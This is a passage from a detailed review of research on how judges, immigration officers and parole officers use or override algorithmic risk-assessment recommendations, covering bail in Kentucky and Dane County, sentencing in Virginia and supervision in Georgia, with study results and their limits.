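To study the differences between judges, Angelova and colleagues classified 43 as "low-skill", meaning they had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the tool, and the other 19 as "high-skill". The high-skill group is about three times as large as the 10% of judges who beat the tool, so it probably includes some who are slightly worse than it. High-skill judges also heard fewer cases each, about 416 compared with 696 for low-skill judges. It is harder to be 90% sure about a judge with few cases, so some judges may count as high-skill for lack of evidence against them.

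On average, high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the tool's, and low-skill judges had rates 3.5 points above it. These averages somewhat exaggerate the difference because the researchers used the same outcomes to sort the judges into groups and to compare them.

The two groups overrode the tool at similar rates, released nearly the same share of people at every score, and became stricter at the point where the recommendation changed. A court that ranked its judges by override rate would therefore learn little about which of them to trust. In the hiring study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), by contrast, managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. The bail judges showed only a weak tendency in this direction. Misconduct at equal release rates is a better measure, but Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that it is too imprecise to grade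 individual judges reliably.

The high-skill judges did not differ clearly from the others in experience, sex, race, party or whether they had a law degree. The only clear background difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Defendants' misconduct rates relative to the tool were also about 2.5 percentage points higher under former officers than under other judges. The researchers suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without weighing many alternatives, but they have no direct evidence for this.

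#### Exceptions to their own habits

To find how the two groups of judges used information differently, the researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the facts the tool uses. They estimated the misconduct that would follow if judges kept to those habits without exception. Both imitations did slightly worse than the tool, by 0.2 points for high-skill judges and 0.7 for low-skill judges. The real high-skill judges did 1.7 points better than their imitation, while the real low-skill judges did about 2.75 points worse than theirs.

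Nearly all the difference between the groups therefore comes from the exceptions, the kind of decision Meehl's broken-leg example was meant to justify. High-skill judges seem to make exceptions for good reasons, while the other judges would have done better making none.

It is less clear what the good reasons were. The researchers coded the parts of the report that the tool ignores, including homelessness, missing phone numbers and the officer's recommendation, and added them to the imitation models. This hardly changed the results, which is odd because judges mostly decided from the report. The codes may miss details that a careful reader would notice, such as how the charge describes the offence. Some of the unexplained difference may also be luck, given how the researchers formed the groups.

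Low-skill and high-skill judges did differ in a few habits. Among people with the same score and otherwise the same recorded facts, low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges. Angelova and colleagues report that an out-of-state address was not a strong predictor of misconduct. Low-skill judges also gave less weight than high-skill judges to a violent charge against an adult, which did predict misconduct. Only 3% of defendants had an out-of-state address, so the difference in how judges treated it explains very little of the gap in misconduct.

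#### Money bail and supervision

Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to set money bail for people with the same score. This probably makes their decisions less accurate, because the report contained nothing about a defendant's finances. A judge who guesses wrong about what a defendant can pay can jail a safe person or release a risky one. High-skill judges more often required supervision (by 13 points), drug or alcohol treatment (9 points) or no contact with a victim (7 points).

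Among people with the same score, those released on bail by low-skill judges committed more misconduct than those released on bail by high-skill judges, by 4.6 points. But the gap was 2.9 points among people released without bail, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. Bail is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence does not show that it is the main part.

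The researchers' method assumes that a defendant's risk is the same whichever judge hears the case. They cite research finding that money bail does not change behaviour, but treatment or supervision might. If it does, some high-skill judges may be better at preventing misconduct after release, not at predicting who is dangerous. This could also distort the extended lines. If lenient judges rely more on supervision, their low misconduct rates partly reflect it, and the tool would match those rates only if defendants released on its recommendation had the same conditions.

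#### After another defendant's violent crime

The researchers also studied what judges did after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case is almost no guide to the risk posed by the next defendant, and the judge was generally not the one who had released the person. Even so, judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The additional people they jailed were mostly ones the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct among those they released did not measurably change.

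The fall was 5.6 points for low-skill judges, and in NBER's chart it is around 12 points in the second shift after the event. High-skill judges did not react. The difference between the groups is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.064). The difference by race is clearer. Non-white defendants were 10 points less likely to get out after such an event, while the change for white defendants was less than one point.

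This is good evidence that some overrides have causes unrelated to the defendant. But the effect fades within a few shifts, so it can explain only a small part of a gap that lasted more than three years.

#### What judges said mattered

The researchers also asked judges to rate how important 19 factors were in money bail decisions. High-skill and low-skill judges gave similar weight to the facts the tool uses, but high-skill judges gave less weight to demographic facts, mainly race, and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Only 28 judges answered, so these differences are uncertain, but they fit the court records reasonably well. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges to ignore race, to consider a person's finances before setting bail, and to learn what later happened to the people they released. Nobody has yet tested whether such training would turn low-skill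 judges into high-skill ones.

### Judges in New York

Two studies of New York City examine how well judges predict misconduct without the researchers' algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated letting it make the decisions. In the version published in 2018, simulated crime, which here mainly means missing court, fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

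These figures are the upper end of a simulation's results, and they describe an algorithm that decides alone, not judges who receive its advice. The mid-Atlantic judges did see a tool's scores, and most still performed worse than the tool.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, more cautiously looks for decisions that no consistent judge with accurate predictions could have made. Suppose a judge releases some people with long records, and 40% of them miss court. The judge also detains some people with short records, and evidence from more lenient judges shows that at most 25% of this group would have missed court, even under the worst assumptions. If the judge's predictions were accurate, releasing the first group would mean accepting a risk of at least 40%, while detaining the second would mean rejecting a risk of at most 25%. Private information can't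 explain this inconsistency, because it would already have affected whom the judge released and detained. The judge must have misjudged the risks, unless the judge cares about the length of a person's record for some reason other than risk, which the test assumes is not the case.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes of this kind. This is consistent with the 90% from the mid-Atlantic city, because Angelova and colleagues count every judge who does worse than the tool, even slightly. Rambachan's test identifies only judges whose decisions are inconsistent with accurate prediction, so a judge could pass it and still do worse than a good formula. The 20% is a minimum, and the method allows judges to differ in how much risk they tolerate and in what they know, so it is a good starting figure for a sceptic.

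### Whether other courts would look the same

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a hard time outperforming the tool because the city had tested and updated it on local defendants, and most judges decided from a sheet of paper that gave them little to add. Bail hearings elsewhere can give judges more information. In Dane County, where the commissioner heard from lawyers before deciding, the tool alone would probably have done worse than the commissioner on some kinds of misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the research comparing judges with algorithms as mixed overall. One possible reason is that human discretion helps more in courts where judges hear something useful about the defendant before they decide.

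## What changed when recommendations were introduced in bail, sentencing and parole

The study of overrides by mid-Atlantic judges could not show how they would have decided without advice, because they had risk scores throughout. Kentucky, Virginia and the US immigration service each introduced or withdrew recommendations on a known date, so researchers can compare decisions before and after. The change affected decisions in all three cases, but judges in Kentucky and Virginia still overrode more than half of the advice to be lenient, and neither state got the lasting fall in detention that its legislature wanted.

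### Kentucky's advice against money bail

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, filled in a checklist and called a judge within 24 hours. The checklist gave 0 to 24 points, mostly for criminal history such as missed court dates. The officer could tell the judge the resulting risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. The judge then set bail in a few minutes.

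On 8 June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the risk estimate. The data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The advice was to waive money bail in 90% of cases, but before the law judges had done so in only 32%. To match judges' earlier practice, the state would have had to set the cutoff for this advice at 4 points instead of 14.

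#### Before and after, across risk groups

One comparison uses high-risk defendants to estimate what would have happened without the advice. Any general change in judges' mood in June 2011 should have affected all defendants, but only those at low and moderate risk received the new recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail (no money bail) rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

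Kentucky changed its scoring in March 2011, so there are fewer than three months of usable data from before the law. The two groups moved in parallel during that time, which is reassuring, but the period is short.

#### Around the cutoff

Albright also compared people just below and just above the 14-point cutoff. Someone with 13 points poses almost the same risk as someone with 14, but judges were advised against money bail only for the person with 13. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cutoff than just above it.

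The advice can't explain all of that gap. People with 13 points were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the advice, which is about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail among people with 14 points.

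The law also made it compulsory for judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points may therefore come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases. If the label "moderate" instead of "high" is worth at most 8.1 points, the largest value that fits the data, the effect of the advice is at least

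6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1 = 4.6 points

The advice therefore raised lenient decisions for these marginal cases by 30% to 40%. This range does not account for sampling error, which is large for the months before the law.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Judges hardly need a score to see that someone with no criminal history who is arrested for a misdemeanour is low risk, yet lenient decisions for these people rose from 66% to about 81% when recommendations were introduced.

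### Advice as protection from blame

Most judges in Kentucky already knew the risk level, so recommendations should have changed very little if they only gave judges information about risk. Albright argues that they changed decisions by reducing the blame a judge would face for a bad release.

In Albright's model, a judge who requires money bail risks little blame. If the defendant pays and commits a crime, the judge was right to be strict, and if the defendant stays in jail, nobody can tell whether that was necessary. A judge who requires no money is blamed for any misconduct that follows. Let *p* be the probability of misconduct, *B* the blame for it, *q* the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and *J* the burden on the judge of jailing someone. The judge requires money when *pB* is greater than *qJ*, or equivalently when *p* is above *qJ*/*B*.

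Suppose *q* is 50%, *J* is 1 and *B* is 5. The judge then requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If being able to say that the legislature recommended release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. Everyone between 10% and 20% now gets lenient bail, even though the judge's forecasts haven't changed. The model predicts more leniency below the cutoff and no change above it, which matches what happened.

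Albright describes the results as consistent with this account, and they don't support a much stronger claim. They are strong evidence against the idea that advice works only by improving predictions. But a judge might also follow a recommendation because it is in a statute, or because agreeing is slightly easier than giving a reason not to. The advice may even have given judges some information. The label "moderate" does not specify how many such people go on to miss court, and a legislature willing to release them presumably thinks it is not too many.

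Some anecdotes support the idea that concern about blame affects officials' decisions. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. But Esthappan argues that scores can also damage the legitimacy of the officials who rely on them when the scores misrepresent risk.

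### Whether the effect lasted

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law followed judges for longer than Albright's, whose data end in 2013. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that release without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said.

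The share of people who got out of jail changed even less. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. Release can rise less than the use of lenient bail because some defendants could already pay and would have been released anyway.

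The median Kentucky judge waived money bail for only 37% of the defendants for whom the waiver was recommended. Some judges waived it for more than 70%, and others almost never did. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, moderate-risk Black defendants were less likely to get pretrial release after the law than white defendants at the same risk level.

The blame account, at least in its simple form, doesn't easily explain the fading, because the statute gave judges the same protection from blame in 2016 as in 2011. Perhaps judges found that this protection didn't help much when voters were angry. Stevenson and Doleac attribute the weak results partly to politics, since Kentucky's judges must win elections and Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature. They contrast this with New Jersey, where governors who supported the reform appoint the judges, and where jail populations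 fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. But New Jersey made many other changes to bail at the same time, so the method of appointment is only one possible reason for the drop.

Kentucky also tried a programme that automatically released some low-level arrestees without bail, leaving judges no recommendation to override. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Because the programme covered only minor offences, the result does not show what would happen if judges lost their discretion over everyone. It does show that a rule can greatly change detention where advice had only a small, temporary effect, and that more people missed court as a result.

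### Immigration officers and the missing release option

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool since 2012 to help officers decide whether to detain or release people while their immigration cases continue. According to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, the tool could originally recommend bond but had lost that option before Donald Trump's administration changed it again. From 5 June 2017, it could no longer recommend release either, only detention or referral to a supervisor. It then referred cases two thirds less often than before, and more than nine in ten of its recommendations were to detain.

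*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after the tool began recommending detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers went against detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases that officers ordered.

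The blame account predicts this, since an officer who released someone after June 2017 had no recommendation to point to. But ICE officers also answer to supervisors who can overrule them, so obedience may explain the result just as well. Hausman adds that the change also altered the tool's flight-risk scores, and that the effects of the scores and the advice can't be separated in the data.

The protection was limited even before the change, since officers rejected advice to release well over half the time and almost never rejected advice to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges follow detention advice so completely. *The Human Factor* also finds that context affects how officers and supervisors use the tool, and highlights the agents' own enforcement priorities and political preferences.

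### Judges before an election

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines how bail judges in competitive partisan elections respond to the same advice under different levels of public scrutiny. Just before an election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

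This fits the blame account well, because the judges had the same information but more to lose from a visible mistake. Judges may also simply be harsher before elections. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges pass longer sentences as re-election approaches, and a judge who detained more people for any reason would match more recommendations to detain. Judges' responses to recommendations to release would help distinguish the two explanations, because a judge trying to avoid blame should follow them more before an election, while a judge who wants to look tough should follow them less.

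In either case, scrutiny made judges agree with the tool more without making their decisions noticeably better.

### Virginia's two sentencing tools

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk tool for sex offenders. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by up to 300%, and a low score left the range unchanged, so the tool should only have made sentences longer. Stevenson and Doleac found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, but sentences for rape fell.

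In their earlier working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suggest that a low score protected lenient judges by serving as a second opinion. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a man whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Another possibility is that the tool convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this less satisfying, because the tool ranks offenders but gives no reoffending rates. There were relatively few cases, so the evidence for either explanation is suggestive at best.

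Virginia's other tool, for nonviolent offenders, is the best-studied use of risk scores in sentencing. After the state increased sentences for violent crime and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their terms, legislators worried about overcrowding. They asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, whom judges could divert from prison or jail. Courts across the state adopted it in 2002.

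The tool applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and faced jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. Diversion meant probation or another punishment in the community, and for people facing prison it could also mean a shorter term in jail.

#### What the advice did

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges responded to the tool but departed from it in systematic ways. In the earlier working paper version, people just below the cutoff for low risk, who received a recommendation for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The online appendix puts the difference in sentence length at about 1.75 months, when the average sentence was 10.7 months.

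Judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion. Hausman quotes published override rates of 57% when the tool advised diversion and 27% when the tool advised against it. According to the 2018 brief, the share of low-risk offenders diverted ranged from about 20% to almost 70% across judges.

Some of these overrides had little to do with the offender. *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews in Virginia, lists the availability of local alternatives to jail among the factors that affect how judges use the tool. A judge may accept that someone is low risk but have no local treatment programme to send them to. A lack of programmes cannot be the whole explanation, though, because diversion rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

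#### No fall in imprisonment or reoffending

To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with ineligible felony offenders before and after its adoption. Incarceration among eligible offenders rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to the others (standard error 0.9), and new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 points (standard error 0.5). With about 64,600 defendants in the data, these estimates are precise enough to make it unlikely that the tool reduced incarceration by more than about 0.7 points or reoffending by more than about 0.2 points.

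The tool failed to produce these gains even though judges were using it. The link between an offender's predicted risk and the length of their sentence became about a quarter stronger after adoption. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and these changes roughly cancelled out. This shift should have reduced crime if the scores had helped judges imprison the right people.

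Stevenson and Doleac considered several reasons why the tool did not reduce reoffending. In their data, prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which counts against the explanation that it made high-risk people more likely to reoffend and so undid the benefit of locking them up. The tool was a weak predictor, with an AUC of only 0.579. A machine-learning model they built using many more facts reached only 0.591, so a better formula would not have helped much. It is hard to predict which people convicted of similar low-level offences will reoffend.

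The main explanation offered is that judges had aims other than preventing reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which suggests they did not find them very useful.

#### Whom the judges favoured

The appendix shows how sentences differed among people with the same risk score, the same recommended sentence and the same judge:

| Group | Sentence compared with similar offenders |
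|---|---|
| Young defendants | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter |
| Married people | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed people | 7% shorter |
| Black defendants | 12% longer |

(The appendix gives these as differences in log sentences, here converted to percentages.)

Age made the largest difference. It is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants tend to have high scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and lengthened their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

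Across the state, the tool had no detectable effect on the gap between Black and white defendants, although the data can't rule out a moderate widening in sentence length. The gap did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, which explains some of the widening. Judges were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

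#### If judges had obeyed

According to the published study, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. The effect on incarceration depends heavily on what "diversion" means. The appendix simulates full compliance in four ways. If every low-risk offender gets no time in custody, the incarceration rate falls by 19 points. If those facing prison get 12 months in jail, it falls by 7 points. If high-risk offenders also get the average sentence that judges gave people like them, the rate rises by nearly 5 points, although sentences become shorter on average.

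These simulations show that judges' overrides prevented some of the reduction in imprisonment that Virginia wanted. Because the simulations cover sentences and not crimes, they don't show whether the public would have been safer if judges had always followed the recommendations.

### Whether sparing the young is a mistake

If the purpose of a sentence is to prevent the offender's next crime, sparing a high-risk 20-year-old from prison is an error. In Virginia, doing so probably led to some additional crime, since prison reduced reoffending there. But the predictions were so weak that most of the people spared would not have been convicted again, so the increase in crime per person was small.

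Sentencing judges weigh blame as well as risk. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they are less responsible for what they do, whereas risk scores count youth as a reason for prison. A judge who understands the score perfectly can therefore still reject the result, and better predictions will not settle the disagreement. Leniency towards the young seems to be a legitimate aim in sentencing that the tool's designers left out.

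This defence covers only Virginia's lenient overrides, such as sparing young people with high scores. Judges overrode advice not to divert 27% of the time. They overrode advice to divert 57% of the time, and most of those people were probably older, because youth raises the score. A judge can spare a 20-year-old without jailing a low-risk 45-year-old, so the harsh overrides need some other justification, such as the seriousness of the offence or a lack of local programmes.

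The discretion that allowed judges to show mercy to the young also allowed them to give Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. No sentencing principle supports this gap, so the defence of leniency toward the young does not cover it. Judges may have been responding to facts missing from the data, but they do not seem to have been correcting for recorded risks that the official score missed. The gap remains the same when Stevenson and Doleac control for their own risk score, which uses more facts and includes race as a predictor.

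It is less clear whether the argument about youth applies to bail, where the law usually gives judges narrower aims. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers in bail cases too, and think that earlier research therefore overestimated how many prediction errors judges make. They may be right about the reluctance, but it does not explain the performance of the mid-Atlantic judges, most of whom did worse than the tool even among defendants aged 25 or under.

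### Overriding a supervision level

Agencies that supervise people on probation or parole usually sort them into levels by risk score. The level determines how often someone must report to an officer, and whether they report in person or by phone. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can move the person up or down, a change called a professional override.

Officers' overrides of recommended supervision levels are easier to check than bail decisions, because everyone under supervision lives in the community and researchers can see who reoffends whatever the officer decided. If officers know something useful, the levels they choose should predict reoffending better than the recommended ones.

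Research has mostly found that overrides make risk levels less accurate at predicting reoffending. J. Stephen Wormith, Sarah Hogg and Lina Guzzo (2012) found this among offenders in Ontario. Thomas Cohen, Bailey Pendergast and Scott VanBenschoten (2016) studied US federal probation, where officers changed about one in ten risk levels, nearly always to a higher one. The rearrest rates of the people they moved were closer to those expected at the original level than at the new one. Many of these people were sex offenders, and officers may have been considering how serious a new offence would be rather than how likely it was.

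#### Georgia's parole officers

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, reach a more favourable conclusion about parole officers in Georgia. The state's tool gives a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The study covers people released from prison between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers overrode the recommendation for about a quarter of them:

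| Recommended level | Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 1,771 | 54.5% |
| Standard | Moved up | 371 | 51.8% |
| High | Followed | 2,979 | 63.3% |
| High | Moved up | 570 | 56.3% |
| High | Moved down | 943 | 62.4% |
| Specialised | Followed | 1,407 | 68.1% |
| Specialised | Moved down | 311 | 66.6% |

These figures add up to 941 moves up and 1,254 moves down. Another table in the study reverses the two totals, but only this version fits the study's reported averages for age and earlier arrests.

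Assamidanov and Powell find that, after controlling for differences between the groups, people whom officers moved to stricter supervision than recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested than people whose officers followed the recommendation. Moving people to more lenient supervision made no clear difference to rearrests. They conclude that officers are good at identifying who needs stricter supervision, and that lenient overrides save staff time without causing more crime.

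The raw rates do not show that officers predicted better than the tool. Officers moved four groups of people to a different supervision level, and each group's rearrest rate was closer to the rate for its original level than to the rate for the next level in the direction of the move. For example, 51.8% of the people moved up from standard supervision were rearrested, compared with 54.5% for standard and 63.3% for high.

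Assamidanov and Powell would reply that the people moved up to stricter supervision did well because of it. This is possible, and any study of supervision overrides faces the same problem, since watching someone more closely may prevent the crime that would have shown the decision was correct. They argue that the true benefit may be even larger than their estimate, because officers tended to move up men and people with violent records, who should have been riskier than others with the same score.

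Other facts suggest that the same people had a lower risk of arrest. On average, they were about a year older than those whose officers followed the recommendation and had fewer felony arrests (5.1 against 5.6) and fewer drug arrests (1.3 against 1.9). The outcome was any new arrest, including for misdemeanours, which a violent record may predict less well than a long one. The estimated benefit also shrinks as more controls are added, from 8.0 points with demographic controls to 6.0 with criminal history added and 5.2 with every control. Officers may therefore have moved up people who were already less likely to be arrested.

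The study describes officers as randomly assigned to parolees, so researchers could have compared parolees whose officers override often with parolees whose officers rarely do. That could have kept officers' choices about whom to override from biasing the results. The main regressions instead compare parolees whose recommendations officers overrode with parolees whose recommendations they followed, so the results still depend on those choices.

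Even if stricter supervision reduced arrests, it might have done so for anyone, so officers might have achieved as much by choosing people at random. The best evidence that they chose well is that moving people down to less strict supervision did no visible harm. If supervision works, those people should have been arrested more often, unless officers picked the ones who did not need it. This inference assumes that the 5-point benefit is real and that the people moved down were no safer to begin with than others with the same score.

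## The randomised trial of pretrial risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin

From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner in Dane County saw the PSA's scores and bail recommendation in a random half of first hearings and decided the other half without them. Kentucky and Virginia gave all their judges the new advice at once, so researchers studying those states had to compare one period with another, or people on either side of a cutoff. Imai and colleagues know of no earlier randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in real criminal courts. In Dane County, the advice changed a small share of the commissioner's decisions and had no measurable effect on what defendants did afterwards.

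### How the trial worked

Two assessors searched court and police databases for each arrested person's record and entered the results in a computer program that produced a report. According to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), the software automatically withheld the report in odd-numbered cases. In the other cases, the prosecutor and the public defender also got copies, usually only minutes before the hearing. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving the report to both lawyers as well as the person deciding.

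One commissioner heard the vast majority of the cases, and he may not be typical of other commissioners. Random numbering made the two halves of his caseload comparable, so the trial is strong evidence about how he used the PSA, but much weaker evidence about how officials in general use it.

The researchers, from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, followed each case for two years. They recorded missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended and several measures of racial fairness. The trial randomised each arrest separately, so someone arrested twice could have one hearing with the advice and one without. The statistical papers avoid this overlap by using only each person's first case. They also cover only the first 12 months of enrolment, which leaves 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The lab's final report covers all 30 months.

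Dane County was changing its bail system in other ways at the same time. It had just cut the typical wait for a first hearing from about 65 hours to 48, and during the trial it stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant and began sending text reminders of court dates to everyone under pretrial supervision. Because these reforms applied to both halves of the caseload, the trial could separate their effects from those of the PSA, which a before-and-after study could not have done.

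### Decisions with and without the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the recommendation with the commissioner's decision in each half:

| Recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Advice not shown (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
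| | **Decision differed from recommendation** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** |

The commissioner departed from 232 of the 948 recommendations he saw, but his decisions also differed from 284 recommendations he never saw. At that rate, he would have differed in about 285 of the 948 cases without any advice. The printout reduced that number by about 53, or 5.6 decisions in every 100 (with a standard error of 2.0). He would therefore probably have made most of the 232 apparent overrides anyway.

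The 5.6 in 100 is a net figure. If the printout also moved some decisions away from the recommendation, for instance because it irritated the judge, it must have moved more than 5.6 in 100 towards the recommendation.

When the tool recommended cash bail, the commissioner set it in 43% of cases if he had not seen the recommendation and 52% if he had. When the tool recommended a signature bond, he set cash bail in 15% of cases if he had not seen the recommendation and 11% if he had. These shifts almost cancelled out, so he set cash bail for about 25% of people whether or not he saw the recommendation.

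When he departed from the tool's recommendations, he was usually more lenient, unlike judges in New York. The tool recommended cash bail for 36% of people, and he gave nearly half of them a signature bond even when he had the printout.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe the changes in decisions as modest in their summary of the final results, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond with the advice, compared with 58% without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for nearly all the difference, rising from 19% to 30%, while the share given larger amounts hardly changed.

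The advice may have influenced the commissioner slightly more than these comparisons suggest, because it may also have affected his decisions in cases without a printout. He told Greiner and colleagues that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing what its advice would have been in those cases. He also said he could not be sure of his guesses, because the assessors searched more records than he could.

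### No change in outcomes

In the final results, 28% of people whose hearings included the PSA's advice were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. The trial found no evidence of the benefits the county had hoped for, or of harm.

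The commissioner had expected a different result. Shortly before the trial ended, he called the PSA "the best tool I have" and said he believed it improved his decisions. When the researchers asked how he would react if it turned out to have had no effect, he said he would be "astonished". His confidence is understandable, since a commissioner cannot see how the same cases would have gone without the scores.

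Imai and colleagues found one possible subgroup effect in the interim data. The advice seemed to make the commissioner more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the PSA rated risky, which would have widened an existing gap between the sexes. The evidence was weak and came from only about 400 women.

### Two explanations for the null result

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their current best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the PSA's score for missing court. The pattern was similar for new arrests.

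If the commissioner kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, those who got out would be safer than the rest, and the relationship would look flat even for a good tool. That could explain part of the flat relationship, but probably not all of it, since he gave signature bonds to around half of the people with a score of 5 for new crime.

Predicting outcomes with the PSA was also difficult because its designers built the formula to work anywhere, without fitting it to any one county. They used about 1.5 million cases from more than 300 jurisdictions. Dane County's police often issue a citation instead of arresting people for minor offences, so the people who reach a hearing may be more alike than those in other places, which would make them harder to rank.

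The other explanation is that the type of bail made little difference to how people behaved. Danser and colleagues estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of people, who would, for example, commit a new offence on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have had little effect, because the bail decisions they informed made little difference.

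The interim data fit this explanation. In Imai and colleagues' table, 29% of people with a signature bond and 30% of those with cash bail of up to $1,000 had a new arrest. The figure was 14% for people with higher cash bail, presumably because more of them stayed in jail. These groups are not strictly comparable, since the commissioner chose who went into each. But the example of people with a score of 5 suggests that the advice mostly added small cash bails, which seem to change outcomes least.

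The 5% estimate also needs caution. Nobody can observe the same person under both kinds of bail, so the estimate depends on a statistical model. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this sort of analysis generally needs stronger assumptions than their own analysis does.

If the estimate is roughly right, a null result was almost inevitable. The advice changed about 6 decisions in 100. If bail affects the conduct of 5% of the people whose decisions changed, the advice altered the behaviour of about 3 people in every 1,000. Some of them would have behaved better and some worse, since the advice moved people both into and out of cash bail, and no trial of this size could detect that. The 28% and 27% are therefore good evidence that showing the PSA to this commissioner made no practical difference, but poor evidence about whether its advice was right.

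### Whether the advice made decisions more accurate

Ben-Michael and colleagues measure accuracy by counting two kinds of error. One is needless cash bail, imposed on someone who would not have committed misconduct on a signature bond. The other is bad release, a signature bond followed by misconduct. They compare the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the tool's advice, and the tool alone.

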